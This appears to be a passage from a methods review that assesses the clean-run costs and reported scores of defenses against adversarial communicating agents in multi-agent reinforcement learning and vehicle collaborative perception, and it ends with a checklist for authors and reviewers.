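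| Attackers present | Filter allows for 1 | Allows for 2 | Allows for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.8% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 52.2% | 53.6% | 70.7% |

Allowing for too many attackers lowered accuracy by about 2 points, while allowing for too few lowered it by at least 16. In this task, a designer who is unsure how many attackers to expect should therefore choose the larger number. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test the higher settings with all agents honest, so we don't know how much those settings lower accuracy when there are no attackers.

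### When the defended clean run is missing

An attacked run can still give a rough upper limit on the performance a defense loses without an attack, U0 − D0. If the defended team does at least as well without an attack as with one, D0 is at least D1, so the loss is at most U0 − D1. This assumption failed for the median filter, whose team scored higher with the selfish agent than with six honest ones because the selfish agent ignored the others and covered cells greedily.

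For R-MACRL, the limit comes from a traffic simulation in which cars must cross junctions without colliding. On the easy map, the success rate was 99.9% without an attack, 87.2% with one, and 96.4% when Xue and colleagues added their filter under attack. The filter therefore lowers the success rate by at most 3.5 points when there is no attack. On the hard map, the three rates were 94.9%, 88.8% and 93.2%, so the limit is 1.7 points. But the last two rates have confidence intervals of 7 to 8 points either way, so the hard-map results don't establish that the filter helps.

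Xue and colleagues' other tests show how much the filter's benefit depends on the attacker's training. In a hunting game with two penalty settings, their attacker cut the undefended team's reward by 40% and 33%, and the filter brought the reward back almost to its clean level. When they froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it, the reward fell again, by about 30% and 20%. They had stopped training the original attacker when the reward reached a preset level, so a longer-trained attacker might have done more damage to the undefended team.

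R-MACRL addresses this problem by training new attackers and new filters in turn, keeping all of them, and using a mixture of filters chosen to do well against the whole set of attackers. Compared with a single filter, the mixture raised the expected reward from 40.7 to 41.8 and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the two versions of the hunting game. The reward rose from 11.3 to 12.4 and from 16.3 to 17.7 in two StarCraft battles, and from −4.2 to −4.1 and from −9.8 to −9.3 in the traffic simulation. These figures don't measure how much reward is lost to the defense when there is no attacker, because every game in the comparison has one.

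Ma and colleagues supplied the missing run three years later, when they used R-MACRL as a baseline for DMAC. The table shows win rates in percent. The attacker learned its messages by reinforcement learning.

| Communication method and task | Clean, no defense | Clean, R-MACRL | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, R-MACRL | Attacked, DMAC | R-MACRL break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC, StarCraft | 81.2 | 80.9 | 27.8 | 33.2 | 60.4 | 5% |
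| T2MAC, Cooperative Navigation | 87.4 | 84.9 | 30.1 | 39.8 | 62.7 | 20% |
| T2MAC, Traffic Junction | 91.7 | 90.8 | 45.8 | 47.4 | 70.4 | 36% |
| T2MAC, Predator Prey | 88.6 | 88.0 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 66.3 | 67% |
| I2C, StarCraft | 76.9 | 76.1 | 22.4 | 29.6 | 58.3 | 10% |
| I2C, Cooperative Navigation | 80.1 | 79.8 | 24.3 | 30.1 | 59.9 | 5% |
| I2C, Traffic Junction | 85.2 | 86.2 | 37.7 | 40.2 | 67.3 | 0% |
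| I2C, Predator Prey | 82.4 | 82.9 | 32.5 | 35.9 | 62.5 | 0% |

R-MACRL's clean loss is small in every task, but so is its benefit, so the break-even rate is high in some tasks. For T2MAC in Predator Prey, a clean loss of 0.6 points and a benefit of 0.3 give a rate of 67%. Without confidence intervals, readers can't distinguish either number from zero, and another set of seeds could give a very different rate. Readers also can't calculate the share of gain lost, because the results don't include a silent team.

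DMAC does much better against both the same kind of attacker and random messages. Against random messages, it won 66.4% to 74.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% to 43.6% for the undefended teams. T2MAC's win rate in Traffic Junction was slightly lower against random messages (43.6%) than against learned ones, which raises doubts about the learned attacker. Ma and colleagues call the attack adaptive, but don't make clear whether they retrained it for each defense.

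Other papers have supplied similar missing comparisons. The MADE paper did so for ROBOSAC, and *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* did so for LUCIA. In that test, LUCIA lost 7.8 AP without an attack, almost three quarters of the loss from ignoring one honest vehicle in every frame. However, a defense's scores in a competitor's paper may be too low, because someone who only wants to beat a rival defense has little reason to tune it carefully.

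### Explaining a defense that improves clean performance

DMAC raised the clean win rate in all eight cases, by 2.1 to 5.7 points. The earlier explanations for this gain were that DMAC spreads communication over more links and gives the team extra practice. Ma and colleagues counted how often each pair of agents communicated, which helps narrow down the reason.

In StarCraft with T2MAC, the busiest link's count fell from 47.3 to 42.5 and the quietest link's rose from 8.2 to 15.2, but the average barely changed, from 28.6 to 28.4. The win rate still rose by 2.5 points, so the improvement didn't come simply from more communication. With I2C in the same task, communication fell by 6% and the win rate also rose by 2.5 points. In Predator Prey, the average rose by about 9% with both methods, so more communication may have contributed to the gains.

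In the same paper, AME raised the clean win rate by an average of 1.0 points, even though it restricts what each agent can use and so has no obvious reason to help in a clean run. DMAC's average gain was 3.2 points. If AME's gain came from something that all the modified teams shared, such as more training or better tuning, about a third of DMAC's gain could have the same cause.

Another possibility is that blocking links helps no matter how they are chosen. Randomly disabling parts of a neural network during training often makes it more reliable, and blocking links could work in much the same way. A good control would be to retrain the team for the same number of steps while blocking the same number of links at random. If that team improved as much in clean runs, the clean improvement would not be due to the adversary, though the protection under attack might still be.

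### Scores that don't fit together

CP-Guard+ subtracts a teammate's feature map from the receiver's and passes the difference to a trained classifier. Hu and colleagues tested it on simulated scenes with one or two attackers and two limits on how much an attacker could change each feature value. They averaged the scores over three attacks and reported them at overlap requirements of 0.5 and 0.7. The fully honest team scored 79.9 at 0.5 and 78.4 at 0.7.

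| Attackers, limit | No defense | ROBOSAC | MADE | CP-Guard+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, small changes | 25.2 / 23.6 | 62.2 / 42.9 | 65.3 / 45.5 | 71.9 / 69.9 |
| 1, large changes | 8.7 / 8.3 | 63.3 / 43.4 | 65.0 / 45.3 | 65.7 / 63.3 |
| 2, small changes | 14.4 / 13.5 | 59.4 / 39.9 | 63.4 / 43.9 | 68.2 / 66.3 |
| 2, large changes | 1.3 / 1.2 | 59.7 / 40.1 | 63.2 / 43.6 | 63.6 / 60.9 |

The published results for CP-Guard+ don't include a run with the defense on and no attacker. Its highest score in any attacked run was 73.4, so at the 0.5 overlap requirement the defense lowers the attack-free score by at most 6.6 points, provided that it does at least as well without an attacker as with one. Given the average benefit against one attacker making small changes, the break-even rate is at most 12%.

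The classifier's error rate suggests a much smaller AP loss without an attack. In a separate detection test, it flagged only about 0.09% of honest feature maps under the smaller limit. At that rate, a receiver with four honest teammates would wrongly reject about one map every 280 frames, which should hardly affect AP. The loss without an attack could therefore be anywhere from zero to 6.6 points, and a single attack-free run would measure it.

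The detection rates are hard to reconcile with the AP scores. CP-Guard+ caught 100% of the attackers that used Carlini & Wagner, under both limits on the size of their changes. If it removed all of them, that size shouldn't matter, because the receiver would never use the altered maps. But CP-Guard+'s AP fell from 69.4 under the smaller limit to 60.6 under the larger one, while the AP scores of ROBOSAC and MADE changed by less than a point. Perhaps the classifier did worse in the full system than in the detection test. An ideal removal run on the same frames would show how much of the drop came from missed attackers.

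The comparison with other defenses may not be fair either. Raising the overlap requirement from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the honest team's score by 1.5 points and CP-Guard+'s by about 2, but it lowered the scores of MADE and ROBOSAC by about 20. Rejecting a vehicle should make the receiver miss objects rather than draw boxes in slightly wrong places, so it is more likely that MADE and ROBOSAC ran with a different detector. If so, 79.9 isn't the right undefended score for them, and much of CP-Guard+'s apparent advantage comes from its detector.

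Two of the tables also seem to contain copying errors. The undefended score under Carlini & Wagner with small changes is 19.03 for both one and two attackers. In the test on attacks missing from the classifier's training data, the five results for the smaller limit are identical to those from the classifier that had seen every attack. These five accuracies average 99.41%, but the table gives 98.23%, so readers can't tell how well the classifier recognized unfamiliar attacks at that limit. With even smaller changes, where the results do differ, the classifier caught 57% of attackers using one simple method when it had trained on that method and 29% when it hadn't.

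Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider fully adaptive attackers who optimize their messages to evade the detector. This omission is significant because the detector is a learned classifier, and an attacker with a copy of it can adjust a message until it passes.

### When a formula stands in for a clean run

*CP-uniGuard* includes a silent run, so its segmentation results can be compared with the gain from communication. A vehicle scored 37.09 alone and 40.45 with honest teammates, a gain of 3.36 points.

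| Attack | No defense | CP-uniGuard | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 21.57 | 39.30 | 66% |
| Carlini & Wagner | 29.80 | 37.95 | 26% |
| Projected gradient descent | 14.34 | 39.34 | 67% |

The Carlini & Wagner attack did the least damage to the undefended team and the most to the defended one. It searches for small changes that cause errors, so some of its messages may have passed the consistency test. Assuming again that the defended team does no worse without an attack, its best score under attack implies that the defense lowers the clean score by at most 1.11 points, or 33% of the gain.

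The paper also gives a formula that limits how often the search for attackers makes mistakes. If α is the chance that an honest group fails the test, β the chance that a group with an attacker passes, m the number of attackers and n the number of agents, the probability of error is at most

(α + β) · m · ⌈log₂ n⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. According to *CP-uniGuard*, this keeps the error below about 2% with ten attackers among 100 agents if α + β is below 0.01. But the formula gives 0.01 × 10 × 7, which is 70%. Reaching 2% would require α + β to be below about 0.0003.

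The formula is even less informative about clean runs. With no attackers, m and the predicted error are both zero, but honest groups can still fail the test with probability α. The derivation counts only mistakes made along searches that lead to an attacker, so it leaves out the mistakes that lower performance in clean runs.

*CP-uniGuard* also gives a guarantee for the threshold that adjusts itself during use. It defines this threshold as the midpoint between a high percentile of recent accepted scores and a low percentile of recent rejected ones, and states that honest groups then pass with probability at least 1 − α. This doesn't follow from the definition. Suppose α and β are both 5%, honest scores are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, and attacked scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.1. The 95th percentile of the honest scores is 0.48 and the 5th percentile of the attacked scores is 0.005,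 so the threshold is about 0.24. About 36% of honest groups would fall below it, although the guarantee allows at most 5%. The threshold would work well if real scores are further apart, but only a clean run can show that.

### Percentages without scores

A relative improvement can look larger than the absolute difference. In their introduction, Ma and colleagues say DMAC improves robustness by up to 81.9% with T2MAC. DMAC's win rate was 60.4% and R-MACRL's was 33.2%, a difference of 27.2 percentage points. Hu and colleagues report that CP-Guard+ beats MADE by 10.03% at the 0.5 overlap requirement, a difference of 6.6 AP.

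GCP shows why such a number isn't enough on its own. Tao and colleagues first designed an attack called blind area confusion, in which the attacker asks the victim for its feature map, works out which areas the victim sees poorly, and places its changes there. Their defense, GCP, compares the vehicles' detections in the current frame and checks whether objects in poorly seen areas have moved plausibly over time. The abstract reports up to 34.69% higher AP than earlier defenses under this attack, and 5 to 8% higher under others.

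GCP's 34.69% gain is about 17 points if it is relative and the earlier defense scored 50, or about 35 points if it means percentage points. Neither figure shows how much performance GCP loses when nobody attacks, because GCP and the other defenses could all be losing some. The attack also targets defenses that check one frame at a time, so it isn't an adaptive attack on GCP's check across frames. In the group's later tests of single-frame attacks, GCP stopped only 28% of those that used blind area confusion.

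### A checklist for authors and reviewers

Authors can avoid most of these problems with a few extra runs:

- Run the same trained team with the defense on and off, with every message honest. If the defense changes the training, give both teams the same number of training steps and tuning attempts.
- Train a separate team without messages, and measure at a point in the task where communication still makes a difference.
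- Remove exactly the attackers' messages in one run, on the same scenes.
- State whether the defense knew the number of attackers or had seen the attacks in training.
- Train a new attacker against the finished defense until it stops improving, and give each team's lowest score.
- Report the whole team's score as well as the victim's.
- Publish a score for every seed and scene, and give differences in points alongside the two scores they come from.

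Reviewers can first try to calculate the clean cost and the share of gain lost. If they can't, they can ask for the missing run. They should also check that all the defenses in a table have the same undefended clean score, that AP stays constant when a defense supposedly catches every attacker, and that printed averages match their rows. For a proved limit on errors, they can set the number of attackers to zero and check whether the limit still allows for false rejections.
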